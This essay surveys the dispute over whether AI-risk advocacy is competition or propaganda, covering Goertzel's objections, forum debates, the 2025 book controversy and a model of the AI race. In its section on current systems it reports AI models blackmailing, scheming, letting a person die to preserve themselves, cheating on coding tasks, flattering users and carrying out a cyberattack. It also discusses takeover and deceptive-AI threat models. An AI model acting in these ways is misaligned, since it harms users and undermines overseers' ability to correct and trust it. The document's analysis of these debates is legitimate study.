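# The dispute over whether AI-risk advocacy is competition or propaganda

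## Who the parties are and what they accuse each other of

AI-risk advocates are people and organisations who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that this calls for action. Many people who build AI think this argument is wrong. Some also say the advocates stand to gain from making it, either as competitors with different values or as propagandists who want donations, customers or a favourable law. The dispute began around 2000 on small mailing lists and forums. By the autumn of 2026 it had reached US election campaigns and the White House, and both sides were still repeating many of the old charges.

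### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Most writers on the subject would also count it as an existential catastrophe if people survived but lived under a machine they could never again overrule.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Older texts often use the term "machine intelligence" for much the same thing.

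The term "Friendly AI", with a capital F, comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit formed in 2000 around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means an AI whose design keeps its goals reliably good for humans, even after the AI rewrites parts of itself.

Much of the suspicion between the parties comes from the idea of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI as a system repeatedly improves its own design. If this idea is right, the first team to build such a system may determine the outcome for everybody, with no time to correct a mistake. A rival's project would then be a danger as well as a commercial competitor.

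FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a marketing tactic in which a seller makes a rival's product seem dangerous. The seller can do this without lying, by raising a worry that the customer cannot easily dispel. Forum commenters were applying the term to SIAI by about 2010.

### The parties

The AGI field of the 2000s was small, and several of the disputants knew each other well. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Ben Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company where Goertzel's team was trying to build AGI, in 2000. Yudkowsky wanted to persuade them to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. He also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel later served as SIAI's head of research, left in what he describes as friendly disagreement, and in 2010 published an essay against the institute's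 central claim. He still builds AGI and runs SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform.

SIAI has changed more than its critics sometimes acknowledge, and calling it a would-be builder of superhuman AI describes its first decade much better than its third. From 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and concentrated on the mathematics of safe design. By 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, and in 2024 MIRI set up a governance team.

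Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, criticised SIAI but did not think AI was safe. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he keeps a dated list of his writings, which includes critiques of the institute's guidelines and of its theory of what a Friendly AI should want, as well as a 2010 opinion piece titled "AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices". He wanted AI to be regulated but not banned, and to be under the public's democratic control. He came to think the social and political dangers were more serious than the technical ones.

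Eray Özkural, an AGI developer at a small Turkish company, was far more hostile. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) called the advocates "AI eschatologists" and classed their forecasts with science fiction. He described his own program as completely passive, able to answer questions and solve problems but without goals of its own, so in his view the warnings did not apply to it.

Some commentators belonged to neither camp. Tim Tyler took part in the forum arguments as an independent writer, and his site, Lotus Artificial Life, collects his essays on evolution, cultural change and machine intelligence. He did not doubt that machines could become powerful. Although he titled one essay "The Singularity is Nonsense", he wrote in another that the intelligence explosion is already happening. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute in 2012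 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran SIAI, read a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or had not yet been answered clearly in SIAI's writing.

The parties of 2026 are much bigger and have much more money. They include the laboratories Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, build the most advanced AI systems and also want more government oversight of them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. The founders of Mechanize, a smaller AI company, answer the advocates at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and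 Besiroglu, 2025). They begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world, and they complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument they could respond to.

Investors and companies also fund two networks of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The networks opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

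Among officials, President Donald Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks are the most prominent critics of warnings about AI risk. The advocacy groups include MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped start in 2014.

### Where the sides overlap

AI builders are on both sides of the dispute. Amodei sells frontier AI and argues for slowing it down. OpenAI's leaders are divided. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, while Altman wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

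Some employees of AI companies are also both builders and, on some points, advocates. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that month that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he saw as unsafe development practices. He accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

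Critics of advocacy often accept some of the danger. Goertzel grants that nobody can be certain AGI will not lead to human extinction, but he objects to the leap from "might" to "almost certainly will". Özkural, though scornful, thought some goals that look benevolent could pose significant risk if a designer gave them to an autonomous machine. Hibbard went further than either. After nearly a decade of criticising SIAI, he won its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a 2012 conference and became a SIAI research associate the same month.

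A hostile opinion piece in Salon (2024) carried the claim that the "doomers", including Tallinn, had done more to accelerate AGI than the people who openly want it sooner. This is the opposite of the usual complaint, and if it is true, developers who think the advocates slow progress have misjudged their effect.

### Four accusations

People who distrust AI-risk advocacy tend to treat four accusations as one. Sacks calls his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports as a label for a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. The phrase suggests money, coordination and political ambition. But the accusations need different evidence, and they do not all apply to the same targets.

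The oldest accusation is that advocates are rivals of the developers they warn about, and want to build AGI first or at least choose who does. Goertzel describes Yudkowsky as having swung for decades between "only I can build safe AGI" and "anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone". To support the accusation, a critic has to point to an actual AI project or a realistic plan for one. SIAI had the ambition to build AGI in its early years, and Anthropic has AI products today. A campaign group with no AI of its own can oppose developers politically, but it is hard to see it as a competitor in this sense.

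A different charge is that advocates exaggerate for money or attention. A charity might do so to attract donors, or a company to make its product sound powerful and itself sound trustworthy. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported the view that Anthropic's dire warnings about its own models were "pure hype", and described the company as presenting itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2026) applies the suspicion more widely. He treats promises about AGI and fears of it as parts of one body of speculation, which drives industry practice and feeds the rhetoric of companies and pundits. Evidence that an advocate earns money from alarm is easy to find but proves rather little, because the accusation is that money or attention has led the advocate to say things they don't believe or lack good grounds to believe.

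Some critics say instead that advocates want rules that hurt their competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulated firm shapes the rules for its own benefit, against the interests of the public or its rivals. Goertzel fears that the alarm could lead to regulatory capture or drive development underground. In September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop", which they tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. People can download open-source models and run them themselves, so these models compete with the ones that large laboratories sell.

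Trump, who also sees a conspiracy, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. His question implies that the rules would ruin the firms requesting them, whereas critics who allege regulatory capture say the rules would enrich those firms. The same rule can hardly do both to the same company, so a critic can't consistently make both arguments.

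The last accusation is that advocates want to keep development in a few hands. Goertzel (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation and perhaps the restriction of advanced AI work to a small set of government-approved researchers. Özkural called the idea of a Friendly AI under United Nations control a dictatorship, and thought it neither plausible nor desirable. This accusation doesn't depend on bad motives, since someone may propose a closed circle of developers out of honest fear, gain nothing from it, and still be proposing a dangerous concentration of power. Goertzel objects to such restrictions but respects Yudkowsky's honesty, and has "no doubt" that Yudkowsky believes his message.

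The advocates' main accusation against developers is that they are risking other people's lives, which Coxon calls "gambling." Advocates can also question motives, just as their critics can. People with shares, a salary or a reputation in AI have a reason to see its dangers as remote, and Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down.

Neither side's motives show whether the risk is real. All four accusations could be true of an advocate who is right that advanced AI is likely to kill a great many people, and a sincere advocate with nothing to gain could still be wrong. Hubinger's reply to Coxon, for example, might help Anthropic by earning it a reputation for candour, or hurt it by admitting that it has no plan, but whether the reply is right depends on the state of alignment research. Motives do matter to listeners who cannot check the argument and have to decide how far to trust the person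 making it. Developers such as Goertzel and Özkural can check it, and both wrote detailed objections to it.

### Chronology

Dates for SIAI and MIRI follow the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, except that its overview puts the change of name in 2012.

- **January 2000:** Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity*, a programme for bringing about greater-than-human intelligence.
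- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found SIAI.
- **May 2003:** Hibbard publishes his critique of SIAI's guidelines on Friendly AI.
- **2006:** SIAI begins its annual Singularity Summits.
- **March 2008:** Hibbard presents his paper "Open Source AI" at the first AGI conference.
- **2010:** Goertzel publishes "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea".
- **2012:** Karnofsky publishes his criticism of SIAI.
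- **2013:** SIAI becomes MIRI.
- **2014:** Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **January 2015:** A conference in Puerto Rico brings AI risk to mainstream attention.
- **2018:** MIRI decides to keep much of its research private by default.
- **2023:** The Future of Life Institute releases an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI training runs.
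- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches with about $100 million.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **November 2025:** Mechanize's founders publish their reply to the book.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI models carry out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
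- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower AI development.
- **14 September 2026:** Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress, and pro-AI super PACs struggle to turn money into victories, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports.

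## The technical disagreement beneath the quarrel

In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. Readers influenced by SIAI filled the comments. Several told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped his work would fail. One compared building one that way to committing the Holocaust, and others made the same case by email. SIAI had helped pay for OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel did not blame its leaders for the comments, but he wanted to see the argument behind them. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) concluded that nobody had written the argument down clearly, and that he didn't believe most of the premises it seemed to need.

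### The claim and its premises

In the essay, which the technology-ethics institute IEET republished, Goertzel disputes what he calls the Scary Idea: that moving toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something very like one, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He disputes how likely this outcome is, not that the danger exists, and he also doubts that people could build anything provably safe.

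Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument, so he assembled one from four beliefs he had met among SIAI's supporters:

- A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values could rapidly turn into something with little respect for them.
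- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He thought the argument worked for anyone who accepted all four premises. He found the one about random minds "reasonably plausible", but wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He was no more confident of this than of its opposite. He doubted that value is fragile, since human values have changed throughout history and vary widely today. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had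 no strong sense of the odds of a good or bad outcome if a takeoff began with an AGI that seemed friendly but hadn't been proven so. He thought researchers would have to experiment with early systems to learn what those odds depend on.

Goertzel's doubts about proof were more definite. A mathematical proof applies to a physical machine only through assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those assumptions. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. If he was right, people who wanted a proof first were in effect asking him never to build AGI.

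He proposed instead that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This plan is safe only if he is right that an early system won't take off by surprise. His disagreement about hard takeoff therefore matters more than the others, yet he admitted he could not confidently give odds on it.

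### Replies on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky started, discussed Goertzel's essay in detail. One found it odd that he had needed to reconstruct the argument, because his version matched what people on the forum had been saying all along. Another thought he had got the premise about fragile value slightly wrong. In this commenter's view, the main worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put roughly human values into a machine in the first place, not that those values would later drift. This argument is stronger than the version Goertzel attacked. The history of human values may show that they survive change, but it doesn't help anyone write them down, and Goertzel himself had called them fuzzy, ever-shifting and hard to formalise. He used that point against proofs of safety, but it applies equally to confidence that an unproven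 design will come out right.

The most concrete defence of the Scary Idea came from a commenter who compared AGI to ordinary software. Programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has tested, because people are bad at predicting what complex code will do. A self-improving AGI would probably have bugs too, including in whatever was supposed to stop it from killing people. Sceptics answered that developers could test the system under restraint and raise its abilities in controlled steps, and that it could repair some of its own faults. The commenter's side replied that an AGI with faulty goals would have no reason to fix them, and that a full test run might itself start the takeoff.

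This exchange explains why SIAI's supporters wanted a proof. They believed that nobody could safely run the experiment, so they could only check a design on paper. One of them added that so few of the possible outcomes are good that anything short of a proof leaves almost no chance of reaching one. Somebody who expects slow progress with plenty of warning has no reason to accept either argument. Some people who took the danger seriously also raised the practical objection that too little rigour ensures disaster, but a team that insists on too much will lose to a less careful one.

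Others argued about whether a very intelligent machine would have reason to spare people. One commenter thought it would, since it could gain more from long cooperation with humans than from quickly seizing resources. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can profit from trading with a weaker one. The reply was that this holds only if the stronger party cannot turn the weaker one into something more useful. A superintelligence might get more out of the atoms in a human body than out of anything the human could sell it. I know of no good answer to this in the discussion, and the sense of connection Goertzel hopes for would have to come from something other than self-interest.

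### The 2012 dialogue

Goertzel took up the argument again in early 2012 with Muehlhauser of SIAI. They agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it was a potential existential risk, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) includes Goertzel's account of a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of SIAI gave to his Rutgers University students in 2010. As he remembered it, she told them that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds.

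Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. Salamon, he recalled, fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he'd had much the same conversation with several other people from SIAI, including Yudkowsky.

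This is his best objection, because the odds for a random draw are weak evidence about a mind that people design, train and select for a purpose. The advocates can still argue that designers will miss what they aim at, but they then need evidence about design and training, which the size of the space of possible minds doesn't provide.

The two men also argued about an imaginary, extremely capable machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to give up this goal. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of sync with the Cosmos". He suggested that real minds do not run entirely on explicit goals, because that takes too much computation, so an intelligent system might drift away from a goal like this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that SIAI had no rigorous argument that such a machine was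 possible. Even if he was right, the machine's new goal might not be one that people would like.

Some LessWrong readers trusted Goertzel less because of the talk of the Cosmos and his belief in psychic phenomena. One reader more helpfully suggested that the two sides had different machines in mind. SIAI's supporters pictured a program that pursues a formula literally, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person.

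Goertzel asked SIAI to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition with no such argument behind it. He would accept a careful philosophical paper, like David Chalmers's recent one on the Singularity, instead of mathematics. Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. The idea was commonly held at the institute, he said, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise them.

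A reader of the dialogue thought the argument was already simple enough: a hard takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, its goals become fixed along the way, the results are horrible unless those goals include everything humans value, and an AI will not arrive at human values by itself. This version is clear, but each step is an assertion without the supporting reasons Goertzel had been asking for.

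### Possible, likely, and likely enough to matter

Goertzel was right that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. But a risk may be likely even if nobody has shown that it is, and Goertzel was too uncertain about hard takeoff to call the risk remote.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn, and each has the same probability once the earlier ones have happened. If that probability is 95%, the chance of catastrophe is about 81%. At 80% it is 41%, and at 50% it is about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, but "highly likely" requires near-certainty at every step, so a critic with moderate doubts about each step can reasonably reject it. A critic who puts each step at 50% is still left with a 6% chance that everyone dies, and no one would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. The calculation also leaves out other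 routes to disaster, including the one that worried Goertzel more, in which malicious people get hold of early AGI.

Many advocates hold a position between the Scary Idea and Salamon's "not zero." In *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a LessWrong user who signs as S.K. argues that a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia would still be a bad idea. This position needs a defensible estimate, though. A commenter warned in 2010 that if uncertainty were enough by itself, people would also have to spend everything on preventing attacks by killer vacuum cleaners.

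An advocate who tells a researcher that success will almost certainly kill everybody should give the researcher a case for "almost certainly". If a developer grants that his project might kill everybody, he should give other people a case that it is safe enough, and finding gaps in the advocate's argument doesn't do that. Goertzel offered part of such a case when he described a gradual path and a carefully raised AGI. He also told Muehlhauser that he would stop work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably be destructive, but that he would probably follow his own intuition over somebody else's. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but less so when the people who disagree would share the consequences.

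### The argument in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares finally gave critics a single text to address. Their argument no longer relies on the idea that an AI's mind would be random. They claim that training AI with anything like current methods will produce systems with strange preferences that nobody intended. Once such a system is more powerful than humans, they argue, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

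Goertzel replied that year with largely the same objection as in 2010. He wrote that AGIs will be humanity's "mind children" and will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. He had also become more confident that intelligence and values are correlated. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more compassion, and humans extend theirs more widely than most other mammals. This evidence is thin, because mammals also raise their young and often live in groups, which might explain their compassion instead, and a machine would have no such history.

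One of Goertzel's readers corrected his claim that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible. The book is about systems made with techniques like today's. Goertzel thinks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, won't become AGI, and he is using a different approach to build his own system, Hyperon. So his disagreement with the book is less direct than his title, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, suggests.

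The founders of Mechanize address current training methods directly. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence, and above all that they rely on an analogy with evolution. The book argues that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted that selecting humans for passing on their genes would produce creatures who love ice cream. But evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all of a network's internal settings directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to learning in a brain, and people tend to absorb the morals they grow up with. For example, someone from a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

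S.K. answers that people raised to disapprove of extramarital sex have it anyway. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another critique of the book, disputes the analogy's account of evolution. It points out that most people still want children, and usually their own, so evolution's aim may have carried over better than the story about ice cream implies. The difference between evolution and gradient descent weakens the analogy but doesn't settle what a trained AI wants, because several motives can produce the same good behaviour in training, and finer control over the network doesn't show the trainers which motive it has.

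A second dispute is about whether developers can learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve the problem while AI is still too weak to kill everyone, and that the solution must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They see a long range between a powerless program and one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to shut down but unable to conquer anybody. They argue that developers will encounter AIs in that middle range and can correct the faults they find, as engineers have with cars and planes.

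In reply, S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has acquired the wrong goals. A story isn't evidence, but this one illustrates a condition the Mechanize argument depends on. People can fix only the faults they see, so gradual improvement protects them from a deceptive AI only if they catch the deception while they can still act.

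### What current AI systems show

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book that lists cases they say fit their theory of "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming. In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

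Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and very human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter too. S.K. thinks some of it is stranger than that, and gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. adds that Grok's outburst followed an ordinary instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It may not matter much which side is right about "alien", since, as a reader of the Mechanize essay observed, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

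An AI could also be both alien and safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that if the fairly good behaviour of today's AIs already comes from a mix of strange drives, stronger systems might behave at least as well for similarly strange reasons. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

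This bears most directly on the premises about random minds and fragile value. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so the models are not random draws from the space of possible minds, and Goertzel's old objection has held up well. The case for extreme fragility looks weaker too, since imperfect training has produced systems that behave acceptably most of the time. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher David Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, though he still put the existential risk from AI at 5% or higher.

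The book discounts friendly behaviour by AI models because developers trained them to show it. Barnett and colleagues object that by this reasoning a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be a poisoner. Their comparison assumes what is in dispute, because people have long experience of colleagues and share a nature with them. It is also fair to give more weight to bad behaviour that training was meant to remove than to good behaviour it was meant to produce. Still, a theory that treats misconduct as confirmation and good conduct as uninformative is very hard to test, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what its supporters would count as evidence against it.

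Evidence about hard takeoff is more limited. Barnett and colleagues point out that models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Goertzel had predicted this gradual progress for the period before AGI, but a hard takeoff would come afterwards. S.K. argues that no current model could survive without people or take over from them, so none has anything to gain by trying. *Transformer* describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since the models are not yet superhuman.

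The same record shows that developers can make weak systems more obedient without a proof of safety, but it can't show whether they will need such a proof later. Lawfare's reviewer thought the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave optimists less reason to be reassured by how rarely AIs cause serious harm, though it didn't show that the models wanted to kill anyone.

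### How a missing argument becomes a suspected motive

A developer who is told that his work will kill everyone, and who asks for the reasons but cannot find them, still has to explain why intelligent people keep saying it. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel, Goertzel came close to an accusation. He suspected that SIAI had no clear argument for the Scary Idea, and that its people might have avoided writing one up because they sensed it had many flaws. He went no further, and continued to treat them as friends who were mistaken.

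In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, a complaint about a missing argument became a complaint about marketing. One commenter suggested that SIAI wanted to give the impression that the end was near without its efforts, while avoiding any definite probability that critics could attack. The discussion also included a joke about a salesman who warns that the next system upgrade will probably crash your computer, and who happens to sell backup software. A self-described supporter and donor demanded formulas, variables and outside research, and said the evidence was too weak to justify giving people nightmares and asking them for most of their money.

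Barnett and colleagues found the book's case just as empty but explained it differently. They call its method theology because it moves from untestable claims about all-powerful beings to a prophecy of doom. Their charge is bad reasoning rather than deceit, since a theologian can be sincere.

The suspicion of deceit depends on several guesses. An argument that one reader can't find may exist in scattered form, as SIAI's supporters said when they told Goertzel to study Yudkowsky's blog posts. If it doesn't exist, the people who believe the conclusion may be relying on a strong intuition, which was one of the possibilities Goertzel himself suggested. Muehlhauser said that he and a colleague badly wanted to write the papers but had not found the time. He also made a public concession that a propagandist would be unlikely to make, that his institute had never properly argued for its most alarming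 claim.

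## Why developers see risk advocates as rivals with different values

Around 2011, Tim Tyler argued on LessWrong that competition could explain SIAI's warnings, whether or not its arguments were any good. He reasoned that whoever builds the first superintelligence will shape the future, so every serious team knows how much it matters to get there first. SIAI was one of many organisations that wanted to be present when that happened, so its warnings about other people's projects looked to him like a competitor spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. He expected all the teams to do more of this as superintelligence came closer.

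### The argument from being first

Özkural complained that SIAI's people were "making AGI code look like a nuclear warhead", or worse, because the code could go off by itself. He asked whether they were trying to stop researchers from getting any funding. Tyler thought this did look like part of their plan. He said that money for advanced machine intelligence was already hard to raise a decade or so before anyone could expect a return, and that many people in the field could easily conclude that SIAI was hindering them as much as helping. He suspected that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, saw SIAI as a group of amateur upstarts.

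SIAI's supporters, whom Tyler was criticising, shared his main premise that the first superintelligence would decide what happened to everyone else. His argument is weakest on motive. An organisation that wanted to hold back its rivals would warn that their projects could end the world, but so would one that simply believed it. It is also hard to know whether the warnings cost anybody money, because funders who stay away seldom explain why.

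Some of Tyler's other comments suggest that a better test is whom a warning covers. He wrote that machine intelligence is a race, that a team which slows down on its own will lose, and that about the only alternative to rapid progress is to sabotage other projects. He didn't expect sabotage to work, since some projects would survive it and the attempt might even speed up research. He also thought negative marketing was common, and gave the example of a prediction about Goertzel's AI company: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". Tyler noted that such tactics usually aim to hamper competitors, not to change the speed of the whole field. If he is right, a warning about one named rival could help everyone else in the race, including the speaker, but a warning that covers every project, including the speaker's own, is a poor way to hamper competitors.

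Another reader thought the conflict was inevitable simply because SIAI and AGI researchers had almost opposite goals. SIAI mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe, while the researchers wanted to achieve big things as quickly as possible, partly to attract grants. On this view, SIAI would have got in the researchers' way even if it had never meant to build anything. Tyler doubted that the goals were so different, because SIAI also hoped to be there at the birth of superintelligence.

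### SIAI's double role

SIAI's early history gives Tyler considerable support. Yudkowsky was already designing Flare, his own language for creating an AGI, when he visited Goertzel's team at Webmind in 2000 to argue for caution. Goertzel calls this a contradiction that has persisted for decades. He adds that Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on how to engineer minds and make safe AGI to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book Goertzel edited in 2005. Goertzel has a stake in the dispute, since he was building a competing system then and still is, but SIAI's original mission fits his account.

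An AI-risk advocate can consistently believe that AGI will kill everyone unless its designers follow a particular approach, and that they are the person to develop that approach. These beliefs would still make the advocate a rival, because other teams could satisfy the advocate only by adopting that approach or giving up.

By the time Tyler was writing, SIAI had become more cautious, but a page on its website still described its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". When a forum reader who found this rather gung-ho asked about it, SIAI replied that the sentence was out of date. The institute had also made Goertzel its head of research and helped to pay for OpenCog. Companies rarely finance a competitor's product, so this counts against the idea that SIAI simply wanted him to fail, though it could also have funded his project to influence it.

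LessWrong readers argued about the same history when they discussed Goertzel's essay on the Scary Idea. One was alarmed to learn that some people might care more about being first than about avoiding a disaster. Another answered that the real aim was to define the future, and that hardly any preference is more political than one about how the future should go. This second reader found it odd that SIAI's supporters had first wanted to build Friendly AI before anyone else because they couldn't trust other people to do it, and only later decided that they couldn't trust themselves either. A defender of SIAI replied that an unwanted superintelligence is about equally bad whoever builds it, so a team that expects to fail gains nothing by building one first.

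The reader who raised the history also said that a team that puts more thought into making its AI friendly is more likely to end up with a friendly AI, but less likely to build the first one. Nobody had a good estimate of either effect.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it, but it came partly from the advocates' side, since Carl Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and three quantities describe them:

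- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety level, s, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI is safe if that team wins.
- Enmity, e, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions (c − s), and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rival. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues leave such cases out.

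Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level of s. The second team can overtake only if it chooses a safety level below s − D, so it has two options:

- It can hold back and let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and a safe one is worth 1 − e to the second team, so holding back is worth s(1 − e).
- It can cut its precautions and overtake. Its own AI is then safe with a probability just below s − D, and a safe one is worth 1, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − D.

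The second team has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, that is, if s is at most D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 minus that safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain briefly that, at that level, the second team would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk. The working shows a complication they pass over. If the second team is certain to lose, it loses nothing by dropping its own precautions, and the leader then has to drop some too. But if the second team did this and won by accident, it would be worse off than if it had lost, so it has reason not to. The formula also describes where the race stops if, as they imagine, both teams start with full precautions and gradually cut them in response to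 each other.

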